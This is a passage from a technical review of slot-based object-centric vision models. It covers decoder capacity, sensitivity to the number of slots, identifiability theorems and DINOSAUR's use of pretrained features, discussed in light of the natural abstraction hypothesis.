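The earlier tokens may explain why this helps with textures. Once the decoder has received part of a brick-covered cube, it can continue the pattern without more information from the slot. The slots are most useful where the earlier tokens don't predict the next one well, such as where a new object begins. A slot may then need to record only that the cube is made of brick, not where each brick lies. A broadcast decoder has to get all of that detail from the slot.

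*When Slots Compete* reports an mBO of 39.4 per cent for SLATE and 26.2 per cent for Slot Attention on the textured objects of MOVi-C. On the more crowded MOVi-E, the scores are 30.2 and 24.0 per cent. SLATE predicts tokens instead of pixels, so the decoder may not explain all of the difference.

Diffusion decoders work in a similar way but remove noise instead of predicting tokens in order. In training, the model adds random noise ε to an image or a compressed version of it. The decoder receives the noisy version *x*ₜ, the noise level *t* and the slots, and has to estimate the noise. The loss is the average of

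‖ε − ε̂(*x*ₜ, *t*, slots)‖².

A diffusion decoder hardly needs the slots when there is little noise, because much of the texture is still visible, but when there is a lot of noise, the slots are its main source of information about what the scene contains. The main benefit of diffusion decoders is that they produce more realistic images when researchers remove objects or combine slots from different scenes.

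These results limit the capacity argument but don't contradict it. The argument assumes that each slot is decoded separately, so a weak decoder can't reconstruct the whole scene from one slot. A SLATE or diffusion decoder reads all the slots together and could do so if that one slot held enough information. The remaining limits are the size of the slots and the competition between them in the attention step. These encourage the model to spread information over several slots, but it could do that by dividing the image into spatial regions rather than objects. A stronger decoder can also rely on its other inputs and make little use of the slots.

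Handling texture also doesn't require a powerful decoder. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) retrained several models with the same pretrained encoder, DINOv2, a successor to DINO. On ClevrTex, FG-ARI was 87.4 per cent with SLATE's transformer decoder, 82.7 with a diffusion decoder, and 89.4 with DINOSAUR's simpler decoder. The models reconstruct different things, so this isn't a clean comparison of decoders. But it suggests that a model can handle texture largely through an encoder whose features already group textures well.

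### Too few slots and too many

*Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* reports the most thorough test of how the number of slots affects segmentation. It uses two new scores to distinguish splitting from merging. As before, A is the number of pixel pairs that the true masks put together, B the number that the predicted masks put together, T the number that both put together, and E the number expected by chance. Then

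adjusted Rand precision = (T − E) / (B − E)

adjusted Rand recall = (T − E) / (A − E).

Precision falls when a predicted mask contains pixels from different objects, and recall falls when one object's pixels end up in different masks. ARI always lies between precision and recall. The scores below are for an image with three objects of four pixels each.

| Predicted masks | ARI | Precision | Recall |
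|---|---|---|---|
| One object split into halves | 0.84 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Two objects merged | 0.52 | 0.35 | 1 |

The researchers tried 225 combinations of training and test slot counts on CLEVR, where eleven slots are enough for ten objects and the background. When they trained Slot Attention with far more than eleven, precision stayed high but recall fell, so the model was splitting objects. Some of the pieces were sensible, such as the separate sides of a cube. With far too few slots, both scores fell because the model merged some objects and split others. Video models and a model trained on several views of each scene showed much the same pattern on four other datasets.

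A model trained with about eleven slots did almost as well when tested with more, and when tested with fewer it mainly merged objects. A model trained with a badly chosen number of slots did not recover when the researchers corrected the number in testing.

The network therefore seems to learn how large a typical region should be from the number of slots used in training. A CLEVR scene with three objects leaves seven of the eleven slots spare, but a well-trained model doesn't usually split the objects to fill them.

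The capacity argument helps explain the splitting. One side of a cube is more evenly bright than the whole cube, so extra slots let the decoder draw simpler regions. Consistent with this, reconstruction quality correlated at 0.88 with precision but only 0.45 with ARI, so choosing the model with the best reconstructions would do little to prevent splitting.

### Predicting the scene from another angle

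Changing the task reduced this sensitivity to the number of slots more than changing the architecture did. Using scenes shown from several virtual camera positions, the researchers trained some models to reconstruct the views they received and others to predict a view from a new position. The scenes needed only five slots. With the prediction task, recall fell much less as the number of slots increased, and the decline was noticeable only at extremely high numbers, such as 48. Slot Attention and a quite different architecture gave almost the same results on this task.

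The proposed explanation is that the viewpoint on a part never changes independently of the viewpoint on the whole object, so storing the part separately doesn't help the model. If the camera moves around a cube, for example, one position and one rotation determine where every side appears, though the brightness of each side may change differently. Representing the cube as a whole is therefore more useful to a network that has to predict the new view than to one that only reconstructs its input image.

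This result is some of the best support so far for the natural-abstraction reading, because the solids became a more stable unit when the task depended on their geometry. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the experiment used rendered scenes with known camera positions. The result supports only part of that reading, since a model that only reconstructs still images did not learn equally stable units.

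In a different test, the researchers gave a video model boxes around the objects in the first frame. This also reduced splitting, but the boxes defined what counted as an object.

### Removing and merging slots

Since the number of objects in a photograph is not known in advance, some recent methods start with spare slots and remove some for each image. MetaSlot keeps a list of 512 prototype vectors, which it learns from slots across the whole dataset. It runs Slot Attention once and finds the prototype nearest to each slot. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps only one of them, then runs Slot Attention again, starting from the remaining prototypes.

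On ClevrTex, MetaSlot raised FG-ARI from 87.4 to 92.4 per cent with the transformer decoder and from 89.4 to 89.6 with the simpler one. It lowered FG-ARI from 82.7 to 77.6 with the diffusion decoder, although Liu and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent across decoders.

In principle, the design could also fail when a scene contains two objects of the same category. Liu and colleagues show prototypes that correspond to categories such as keyboards and umbrellas. If two umbrellas in one photograph match the same prototype, MetaSlot treats one of their slots as a duplicate. The binding-problem survey found the same difficulty in slots tied to a category. Several umbrella prototypes would reduce the problem but would not rule it out.

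*When Slots Compete* instead merges slots that attend to the same place. If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are two slots' shares of image patch *i*, their overlap is

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ).

The method merges the pair of slots with the greatest overlap, giving more weight to the slot with more attention, and repeats this until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold. Adding it to DINOSAUR after training raised mBO on MOVi-C from 42.4 to 44.5 per cent. Using it during training as well raised mBO to 48.4 per cent.

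Because the slots' shares of a patch add up to 1, this overlap is at most one third, which it reaches when two slots each take half of every patch. The method can merge slots that share an object's patches in this way. But if one slot takes the left side of a cube and another takes the right side, their overlap is 0 and the method leaves them separate.

Merging raised the mIoU of SlotDiffusion, which has a diffusion decoder, from 57.2 to 64.5 per cent but lowered its mBO from 61.5 to 60.5. After merging, mIoU is higher than mBO, which would be impossible if both scores were averaged over the same true masks. One possible explanation is that *When Slots Compete* averages mIoU only over matched pairs, which would leave out any object without a mask of its own.

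### How the settings decide what counts as an object

Slot size and decoder strength limit how complicated a region can be, and the number of slots limits how many regions there are. Methods that reduce the number of slots introduce new settings. *When Slots Compete* starts with 12 slots on MOVi-C and 25 on MOVi-E, and estimates a separate threshold for each dataset. MetaSlot uses 512 prototypes, and that number affects how readily it treats two slots as duplicates.

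This dependence on settings doesn't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, which allows for several natural levels. The sides of a cube, the cube and a stack of cubes could all be natural units, and the settings could determine which of them a model returns. If so, the model should return one of these units rather than arbitrary fragments, and small changes to the settings should usually not change which one it returns.

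GENESIS was stable across a wide range of settings with a broadcast decoder, but not with a more powerful one. The models that predicted new views were also stable, while Slot Attention trained on reconstruction was not.

It is still unknown whether the fragments are natural parts, because CLEVR's ground truth labels only whole objects. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* suggests using datasets with masks at several levels of detail. Such a dataset would be useful if it included parts whose boundaries don't follow changes in brightness, such as a mug and a handle of the same colour. If extra slots separated the handle from the mug, the settings would determine whether the model segments the scene into objects or parts, but if they separated the lit side from the shaded side, the settings would only determine the size of the patches.

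## Proofs about when slots must match objects

A proof can cover every model that reproduces the images perfectly, whereas experiments on slot size and decoders only cover particular networks and images. The hidden factors are identifiable if all such models must recover the same ones, apart from harmless relabelling, such as a sphere ending up in slot 5 instead of slot 2. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents is similar, but it assumes the division into parts, while a theorem about slots has to show which pixels go together.

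### Why a perfect fit is not enough

Suppose each image shows one shape, and only its position *a* and brightness *b* vary, each following its own standard bell curve independently of the other. Now define

*u* = (*a* + *b*) / √2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*) / √2.

Like *a* and *b*, *u* and *v* are independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder that receives *u* and *v* can compute *a* and *b* and draw the same image. A model that stores *u* and *v* therefore fits the data perfectly, but neither number is the position or the brightness. Moving the shape without changing its brightness changes both *u* and *v*.

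Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. For any two or more independent factors, another set of factors has the same statistics but mixes all the original factors together. A representation is disentangled if each part tracks one factor. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains that a representation disentangled for one set must be entangled for the other. Identifying the true set without labels therefore requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

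The same trick works on slots. A model could store one mixture of a sphere's and a cube's positions in slot 1 and another mixture in slot 2, as long as its decoder can combine the slots to undo the mixing. A decoder that draws each slot separately can't undo it. For scenes made of objects, it is therefore useful to assume that the true renderer also draws each object separately.

### One slot per pixel, and objects that do not split

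Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, turned this idea into what they describe as the first identifiability result for object-centric learning. They assume that a renderer turns K true slots into an image, and that the image uniquely determines the slots. The slots may be correlated, just as a coffee cup makes a table more likely even though the two are separate objects. The proof therefore doesn't need the independent random draws that produce CLEVR scenes.

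Their first condition on the renderer is compositionality, which means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. Let I*ₖ*(z) be the set of pixels that change when the numbers in slot *k* change slightly in scene z. Then no two of these sets may overlap:

I*ₖ*(z) ∩ I*ⱼ*(z) = ∅ whenever *k* ≠ *j*.

The sets can differ from scene to scene, so objects can appear in different places.

Compositionality stops two slots from sharing an object, but one slot could still hold two objects. The second condition, irreducibility, rules this out by requiring that no object split into independent parts. To define it, take a set of pixels S and make a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each number in the slot. Each entry gives how fast that pixel changes as that number changes. The rank of this table is the number of independent ways in which the pixels can change. An object is irreducible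 if, however you divide its pixels into two sets S₁ and S₂,

rank(S₁ and S₂ together) < rank(S₁) + rank(S₂).

The two sets then share some information. If the ranks add up exactly, the sets share nothing, and the slot contains two objects.

### Is an evenly coloured object irreducible?

This case follows from Brady and colleagues' definition, although they don't work through it. Suppose an image one pixel high contains grey bars on a black background, and each end of a bar covers only part of a pixel. The pixels in the middle of a bar change only with its brightness, while those at the ends also change with its position.

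| Image | Numbers that vary | Rank of left part | Rank of right part | Rank of both together | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One even bar, cut in half | 1 brightness, 1 position | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One bar with two tones, cut where they meet | 2 brightnesses, 1 position | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Two separate bars | 2 brightnesses, 2 positions | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Two separate bars that always match in brightness | 1 brightness, 2 positions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

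The even bar is irreducible however its pixels are divided. The two-tone bar is also one object, because its halves always move together. By the same reasoning, a cube painted in two colours should stay in one slot.

The last row is less intuitive. Two bars that move separately count as one object if their brightness always matches, because shared brightness links them just as a shared position would. Brady and colleagues point out that both kinds of link fit their definition, which gives physical bodies no priority over patches of colour. Shared location corresponds to common fate, the tendency to see things that move together as one object, and shared colour or texture corresponds to the tendency to group things that look alike.

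In CLEVR, however, the script draws each solid's colour separately, so two red cylinders are two objects under this definition even when they touch.

An object can also be too complicated to be irreducible. If every pixel on a cube had its own independent latent variable, the ranks of the cube's parts would always add up to the rank of the whole, and the cube would count as separate pixels rather than one object. An irreducible object must therefore have more pixels than latent variables.

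### The theorem

Suppose the renderer satisfies both conditions. Suppose a model can encode and decode every image perfectly, its decoder is compositional, and its slots contain as many numbers in total as the true slots. Brady and colleagues prove that each of the model's slots then contains all the information about exactly one object and none about the others. The information may be in a different form, so a slot could still mix its object's colour and position, as *u* and *v* did.

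The proof relies on the slots' limited capacity. For the two separate bars in the table, the model has two slots of two numbers each. If one slot drew the left half of each bar and the other drew the right halves, each slot would need four numbers. Irreducibility ensures that any such mixture needs more numbers than the model has. The argument resembles the earlier explanation of why small slots favour whole solids, but it covers every way of mixing the objects.

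The theorem doesn't hold if the model's slots contain more numbers than the true slots, and in most successful models they contain many more. Slot Attention uses 64 numbers for each CLEVR object, although about seven would describe its shape, size, colour, material, position and rotation.

To measure how far a decoder is from being compositional, Brady and colleagues define the compositional contrast:

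C = Σₙ Σ*ₖ*<*ⱼ* ‖∂*f*ₙ/∂z*ₖ*‖ × ‖∂*f*ₙ/∂z*ⱼ*‖.

Here *f*ₙ is the value of pixel *n*, and ‖∂*f*ₙ/∂z*ₖ*‖ is how strongly it responds to slot *k*. Suppose a pixel's rates of change with respect to the two numbers in slot 1 are 3 and 4, so its response to slot 1 has a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If its response to slot 2 has a strength of 2, the pixel adds 5 × 2 = 10 to the contrast, and if it doesn't respond to slot 2, it adds 0. The contrast is zero only if no pixel responds to more than one slot. A second theorem, which also assumes the right number of dimensions, shows that a model identifies the true slots if its reconstruction error and contrast are both zero.

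### Testing the theorem

Brady and colleagues first tested this on artificial data instead of images. They drew three random numbers for each slot and passed them through a small random network to produce 20 outputs. They trained 180 models with two, three or five slots, varying the weight on the contrast. To score a model, they measured how well each true slot could be predicted from its best-matching model slot, then subtracted how well the model slots predicted true slots they were not matched to. Models with low reconstruction error and low contrast scored well. This also held when the slots were correlated, though the researchers left out the subtraction in that case.

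These data leave out a large part of the problem, because each slot always controlled the same 20 outputs. In an image, an object occupies different pixels when it moves.

The second test used 100,000 images of two to four coloured shapes. Brady and colleagues trained MONet, Slot Attention and a simpler autoencoder without adding the contrast to the loss. The contrast still fell during training, and models with lower contrast and lower reconstruction error generally identified the objects better, but the slots also contained some information about other objects. The models had more latent dimensions than they needed, and Brady and colleagues suggest that the decoder did not use the extra information, which would leave the masks looking clean. Each shape had a single colour, so this test can't distinguish finding objects from finding patches of colour either.

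### Additive decoders and unseen combinations

Lachapelle and colleagues, in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023), relax the rule that each pixel depends on one slot. They study decoders that draw a picture from each slot and add the pictures together:

*f*(z₁, …, z*ₖ*) = *f*₁(z₁) + … + *f**ₖ*(z*ₖ*).

Several slots can then affect one pixel, as long as none of them changes how the pixel responds to the others. If the pictures are also sufficiently non-linear, the slots are again identifiable.

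Additivity also determines what unseen combinations look like. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 when two objects are in states A and B, 0.5 when only the first changes to A′, and 0.4 when only the second changes to B′. If both change, the value must be 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7, even if no training image contained that combination.

Addition is a poor model of one object hiding another. Where two grey discs of brightness 0.5 overlap, an additive decoder gives 1, but a real picture shows only the front disc, at 0.5. Slot Attention's decoder avoids this with masks that must add up to 1, so each slot's contribution depends on the others. The decoder is therefore not additive, and Lachapelle and colleagues left decoders with masks to future work.

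An autoencoder must recognise a new combination as well as draw it correctly. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that an autoencoder generalises to new combinations if its decoder has a suitable structure and training keeps the encoder and decoder consistent with each other. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports that object-centric models did better than ordinary ones at answering questions about harder unseen combinations of properties in three sets of rendered scenes. This result fits the theory, though the models don't meet its exact conditions.

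### Interaction asymmetry

Objects in a picture often affect one another, as when a shiny cube reflects a cylinder. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) therefore drops the assumption that objects don't interact, and instead requires parts of the same object to interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. For example, the front half of a car has to move with the back half for it to remain a car, while the whole car can move without changing the street.

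Brady and colleagues use derivatives to measure the complexity of interactions between slots. If two slots never affect the same pixel, they have no interaction. If both affect a pixel but neither changes how the pixel responds to the other, their interaction is first-order. If one changes the pixel's response to the other, but only at a constant rate, it is second-order. The theorem allows interactions up to order *n* between slots, and requires that no slot can be split into two parts without an interaction of order *n* + 1 between them. With *n* = 0, these conditions are equivalent to compositionality and irreducibility. With *n* = 1, the theorem covers additive decoders. They prove it only up to *n* = 2, but expect the method to extend further.

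At *n* = 2, a pixel's value can include products of numbers from different slots. For example, if a cube of shininess *s* reflects a cylinder of brightness *b*, the reflection could add *s* × *b* to a pixel. This works only while both solids stay still, because when they move, the reflection moves onto some pixels and off others, which a fixed product of two numbers can't describe. Even this theorem therefore covers only a simplified kind of reflection.

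Brady and colleagues also built a model with a transformer encoder and decoder, with one penalty on the information in the slots and another on pixels that attend to several slots. The table gives two scores in per cent. The first is the ARI when each pixel is assigned to the slot that affects it most. The second is the average share of the influence on a pixel that comes from that slot.

| Encoder and decoder | Penalties | Sprites, ARI | Sprites, share | CLEVR6, ARI | CLEVR6, share |
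|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, broadcast | None | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, transformer | None | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Both transformers | None | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Both transformers | Interaction only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Both transformers | Information only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Both transformers | Both | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

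Using both penalties helped, but most of the gain came from the information penalty, which earlier models already used. Adding the interaction penalty raised the ARI by one point on Sprites and not at all on CLEVR6. Brady and colleagues found that the information penalty can reduce interactions by itself. A higher share isn't always better, because the broadcast decoder got its 95.3 per cent on CLEVR6 while failing to draw the reflections.

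### Assumptions about the slots

Another approach restricts the slots' statistics instead of the renderer. *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori, Locatello and colleagues, 2024) represents each slot as a bell-shaped cluster with its own centre, spread and share of the image. In each round, the method calculates the probability that each feature belongs to each cluster, then updates the clusters.

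Combining the clusters from all the images gives one large mixture of bell curves. Kori and colleagues prove that if the slots follow such a mixture, and the decoder is piecewise linear and maps different slots to different outputs, the slots are identifiable up to their order and a linear transformation plus a shift. This result leaves less ambiguity within each slot than the 2023 theorem, and it doesn't require an additive decoder.

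In a test with artificial two-dimensional clusters, separate training runs learned nearly the same structure, with an average correlation of 0.93 after alignment. On CLEVR the correlation was 0.66, which a transformer decoder raised to 0.73. Ordinary Slot Attention scored 0.56. These CLEVR scores compare runs with one another, not with the true properties of the objects. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement between runs, but models could also agree because they all cut images into the same stripes.

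Two papers from October 2026 address related questions. *LinSlot* proves that attributes such as colour and shape are identifiable within a slot if each follows its own mixture of bell curves and their contributions are additive. With eight colours and three shapes, for example, the slots form 24 clusters, and a factor that mixed the two attributes would need all 24. *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* analyses the attention step and reports that a version with no learned parameters performs almost as well as Slot Attention on PASCAL VOC photographs. The attention step may therefore form clusters largely by itself, but whether those clusters are objects depends on the features it receives.

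### Shadows, glass and hidden objects

Rendered scenes can break the one-slot-per-pixel rule. A pixel on the border between two objects may mix their colours. A shadow makes the floor's brightness depend on the object casting it, and a pixel seen through coloured glass depends on the glass and whatever is behind it. CLEVR6 contains shadows and reflections.

Lighting causes a more basic problem. CLEVR's script moves the lamps in every scene, and moving a lamp changes pixels on many objects. The slot that stores the lamp's position therefore affects pixels that other slots also affect. Strict compositionality would then allow only one slot for the whole scene, unless you treat the lighting as background knowledge.

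The assumption that every object can be recovered from the image fails when one solid completely covers another. The 2023 theorem also requires every combination of slot values to be possible, including those that put two objects in the same place. The 2024 theorem relaxes this requirement but still doesn't cover the abrupt change when one object passes in front of another. Kori and colleagues didn't study occlusion.

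Interchangeable slots also pose a technical problem. Swapping the contents of two slots produces the same image, so the image doesn't determine their true order. Brady and colleagues expect that they can adapt their proof to handle this.

Slot Attention scores 97 per cent on CLEVR6 despite these violations, so models can find objects without meeting the exact conditions. But the 2023 theorem doesn't estimate how much error a small violation causes, whereas the theorem about natural latents does. Anyone who applies the 2023 theorem to real images has to assume that a few shadows make little difference.

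### Perfect models and trained ones

The theorems show that a learner can recover objects without labels if the world has the right structure. This supports part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because every sufficiently good learner with the right constraints would divide such a world in the same way. Experiments are needed to test whether real scenes have this structure and whether training produces such learners.

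The models' poor results on ClevrTex show how much the second question matters. A ClevrTex object takes hardly more numbers to describe than a CLEVR solid, so the two datasets meet the theorems' criteria about equally well, apart from the shadows and other violations they share. ClevrTex is hard because a model must learn to draw brickwork or fabric from a short description, which the theorems don't cover.

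The theorem applies only to networks that reproduce the images perfectly with the minimum number of dimensions. A network that splits a two-coloured cube into two slots doesn't do this, so it isn't a counterexample. A network that keeps the cube whole doesn't confirm the theorem either, because it might have relied on the cube's outline, its position or a familiar combination of colours.

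## Trials on photographs with pretrained features

Slots have to describe textures such as brickwork and fabric only because the loss compares pixels. DINOSAUR removes this requirement by having the slots reconstruct the features that a pretrained network computes for image patches. Seitzer and colleagues, who introduced it in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, believe it was the first slot model to find objects in unrestricted photographs without labels or motion. Models that reconstruct pixels fail on such images.

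### Reconstructing features

DINOSAUR starts from a vision transformer that DINO has trained on ImageNet. The transformer's weights stay frozen. It turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patch features, or 784 if the patches are smaller, and each feature is a list of 768 numbers. Slot Attention groups the features into slots, and a decoder tries to reproduce the features from the slots. The loss is

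L = ‖y − h‖²,

where h is the list of patch features and y is the decoder's reconstruction.

Seitzer and colleagues argue that a pixel loss mainly rewards matching colour statistics, at least early in training. Matching colours lowers the error quickly, but it finds objects only where each has its own colour. DINO features vary much less within an object than colours do.

In the earlier example of two objects with a dark half and a light half each, a pixel loss favoured grouping the halves by brightness. Suppose the objects are a mug and a dog, and each pixel is replaced with a one-number feature, which is 0.2 and 0.3 on the two halves of the mug and 0.7 and 0.8 on the two halves of the dog. Each slot can still produce only one value. If each slot takes one object, the squared error is 0.0025 everywhere. If one slot takes both dark halves, it has to average 0.2 and 0.7, and the error rises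 to 0.0625, so the loss now favours grouping the halves by object. But if the dog were a second mug with the same features, one slot could take both mugs without increasing the error.

Seitzer and colleagues tried two decoders. The MLP decoder works like a spatial broadcast decoder but outputs features instead of colours. The transformer decoder works like SLATE's but predicts patch features instead of tokens, one patch after another. It doesn't output masks, so the researchers use its attention to each slot as the masks.

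### Results against blocks and clusters

The comparison includes k-means, which groups one image's DINO features into a fixed number of clusters. Every method uses 11 slots, blocks or clusters on MOVi-C and 24 on MOVi-E. All scores are percentages.

| Method | FG-ARI, MOVi-C | mBO, MOVi-C | FG-ARI, MOVi-E | mBO, MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular blocks | 43.8 | 27.5 | 45.4 | 24.3 |
| k-means on DINO features | 48.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
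| Slot Attention | 43.8 | 26.2 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
| SLATE | 43.6 | 26.5 | 44.4 | 23.6 |
| DINOSAUR (MLP decoder) | 68.6 | 39.1 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

Slot Attention and SLATE do no better than the blocks here. SLATE's result depends on who trained it. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) quotes later SLATE figures of 49.5 FG-ARI and 39.4 mBO on MOVi-C, so DINOSAUR's clear advantage over SLATE on that dataset is in FG-ARI only.

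The next table gives results on photographs, with block scores from *SPOT*.

| Method | FG-ARI, PASCAL VOC | mBO, PASCAL VOC | FG-ARI, COCO | mBO, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular blocks | 13.9 | 24.7 | 22.7 | 16.8 |
| Slot Attention | 12.3 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 17.2 |
| SLATE | 15.6 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| DINOSAUR (MLP decoder) | 24.6 | 39.5 | 40.5 | 27.7 |
| DINOSAUR (transformer decoder) | 24.8 | 44.0 | 34.1 | 31.6 |

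DINOSAUR does far better than the blocks on both datasets, but its masks are still poor. An mBO of 31.6 means that the overlap between an object and its best-matching mask is, on average, less than a third of the area they cover together.

The k-means scores show how much of the grouping is already in the features. On MOVi-C, k-means achieves 11.0 of DINOSAUR's 11.6-point gain in mBO over blocks, but only 5.1 of its 24.8-point gain in FG-ARI. The pattern is similar on COCO, where k-means achieves about two-thirds of DINOSAUR's gain over blocks in mBO and about a quarter of its gain in FG-ARI. In *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*, Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025) report a COCO FG-ARI of 27.4 and mBO of 24.7 for k-means on DINOv2 features. Their DINOSAUR model, also with DINOv2 features, scores 42.5 and 28.8.

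The pretrained features therefore already mark out regions quite well, and training the slots mainly helps to separate one object from another. On MOVi-E, k-means with 11 clusters has an mBO of 35.2, higher than the 32.7 of DINOSAUR with 11 slots, although k-means with 24 clusters has a lower mBO than the blocks.

### Which part of the design matters

DINOSAUR uses the pretrained network's features both as the input to the slots and as the target of the reconstruction. Seitzer and colleagues tested the two uses separately on COCO. When they kept DINO's features as the input but reconstructed pixels, the masks were stripes, whether they froze the pretrained network or trained it further. When they used the features only as the target and trained a new convolutional encoder from scratch, FG-ARI was 40.9 and mBO was 27.9, almost the same as with the frozen transformer. Success on photographs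 therefore depends on the target, and a stronger encoder is not enough to make pixel reconstruction work.

The choice of self-supervised method for pretraining the target network mattered little. Features from DINO and two related methods, MoCo-v3 and MSN, gave FG-ARI scores between 40.4 and 40.9. Features from MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden patches, gave 37.7, and mBO was about 28 for all four. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this kind of agreement between networks trained on different objectives, but all four networks were transformers trained on ImageNet. When Seitzer and colleagues used a convolutional network pretrained with DINO as both encoder and target network, mBO fell from 27.7 to 22.9, and the masks partly followed position instead of content. Supervised pretraining also gave worse masks. With the transformer decoder, features from an ImageNet classifier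 gave an mBO of 26.3, compared with 31.6 for DINO features.

Decoder capacity still matters when the model reconstructs features. With 784 patch features of 768 numbers each, the transformer decoder put the whole image into one or two slots, and FG-ARI on COCO fell to 13.1. Shrinking the grid to 196 features raised the score to 35.8. GENESIS collapsed in the same way when Engelcke and colleagues gave it a more powerful decoder.

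### Objects or categories

The two decoders group photographs differently. The table gives their scores on COCO.

| Decoder | FG-ARI | mBO, objects | mBO, categories | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 40.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | 34.1 | 31.6 | 39.7 | 0.16 |

The transformer decoder has about half the reconstruction error of the MLP decoder and produces tighter masks, but it tends to put several objects of one category in the same slot. Its mBO is 8 points higher for categories than for objects, compared with 3 points for the MLP decoder. A plausible reason is that the earlier patches give the transformer decoder each person's location, so a slot that records only "people" is nearly enough. As with pixels, the model that reconstructs its target better is worse at separating objects.

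MOVi-C scenes rarely contain two objects of the same category, so a model that merged such objects could go unnoticed. To test for this, Seitzer and colleagues rendered new scenes in which all the objects were identical. The MLP version of DINOSAUR scored 68.1 on these scenes and 68.6 on the ordinary ones, so it separates identical objects, presumably by their positions. This is good evidence that, at least in rendered scenes, it doesn't just group patches by category.

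The number of slots also affects the level of grouping. On COCO with the transformer decoder, seven slots gave the best masks for categories and nine to eleven the best for objects. In the examples Seitzer and colleagues show, too few slots merged related objects and too many split objects into parts. If that held generally, changing the settings would move the model between natural levels of grouping, as the natural abstraction hypothesis allows, but a model that puts two dogs in one slot no longer has a separate vector for each.

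### Where the grouping comes from

ImageNet is organised around named categories, so most of its photographs show one main object, large and near the centre. DINO is trained to produce similar features for different crops of the same photograph. When a dog fills the picture, the crops usually show parts of that dog, but in a street scene they might show a bus and a shop front. Some of the grouping in DINO's features may therefore come from the way people took and selected the photographs, much as the CLEVR script helped with grouping by giving each object a single colour.

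The results with MAE are evidence against the strongest version of this explanation. MAE does not compare crops, yet DINOSAUR works well with its features. Seitzer and colleagues used MAE features as both input and target with the MLP decoder and obtained an FG-ARI of 42.3 on COCO, the highest of the four pretraining methods. Framing could still matter in other ways, since MAE learned from the same centred photographs.

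Evidence from less curated images is indirect. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 were trained on much larger collections of web images than the original DINO. *Slot-RAE* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) reports the mBO of DINOSAUR with a transformer decoder using features from each of the three models. On COCO, it was 31.6 with DINO, 33.3 with DINOv2 and 29.3 with DINOv3. On PASCAL VOC, it was 44.0, 43.2 and 45.2, respectively.

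The grouping therefore doesn't depend on ImageNet alone, but even a thousand times as many images would not remove the effect of framing if people aimed the camera in all of them. DINOv2 was also trained on web images selected partly for their similarity to curated collections, including ImageNet. The three networks differ in more than their data, so a direct test would pretrain the same network twice by the same method, once on centred photographs and once on frames from a camera that nobody aims.

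Training with a limited number of slots also pushed pretrained features towards individual objects. In FT-DINOSAUR, Didolkar and colleagues kept a frozen copy of DINOv2 as the target and trained a second copy as the encoder. Before this training, the main patterns in the features often marked the same part in several people, such as their heads. Afterwards, the patterns tended to separate the people and group each person's parts together. Running k-means on the new features instead of the original ones raised FG-ARI on COCO from 27.4 to 34.0 and mBO from 24.7 to 28.7.

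### From rendered scenes to photographs and back

A model that has learned a general way of finding objects should work on scenes unlike those it was trained on. Didolkar and colleagues built a benchmark of seven datasets to test this. They train models on COCO and test them on ClevrTex, MOVi-C, MOVi-E, ScanNet, YCB and EntitySeg, a varied collection of photographs with detailed masks. The six test sets contain 18,874 images.

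DINOSAUR, SPOT and SlotDiffusion all transferred reasonably well from COCO. Linear probes recovered an object's category about as well from the slots of the COCO-trained DINOSAUR as from those of models trained on each test dataset, but they recovered its position 11 per cent less well.

Didolkar and colleagues then trained DINOSAUR on each dataset. Models trained on photographs (PASCAL VOC, COCO and EntitySeg) did well on rendered scenes, but models trained on rendered scenes did poorly on photographs. Training on rendered scenes transferred well to a group they call "hybrid", which includes the MOVi sets, ScanNet and YCB. Yang and Yang counted ScanNet and YCB as real.

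Every model in this comparison received features from a network pretrained on photographs, so poor features can't explain why a model trained on ClevrTex fails on COCO. The grouping that the slots and decoder learned from rendered scenes doesn't transfer, which suggests that it depends on regularities in those scenes. A model trained on COCO does separate the objects in ClevrTex, even though it hasn't learned that the ClevrTex script generates objects that never touch and come in three sizes. That is better evidence of a general ability than a high score on the training dataset, although the rendered scenes are also easier.

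Variety in the photographs seems to matter less than their complexity. PASCAL VOC has fewer categories than COCO and often only one large object per image, but training on it gave similar results on the other datasets. In trials with up to 240,000 COCO training images, performance stopped improving at about 8,000 images on COCO and about 16,000 on the other datasets. The slots may be learning a fairly simple rule for grouping features, with most of the knowledge about the visual world coming from the pretrained network.

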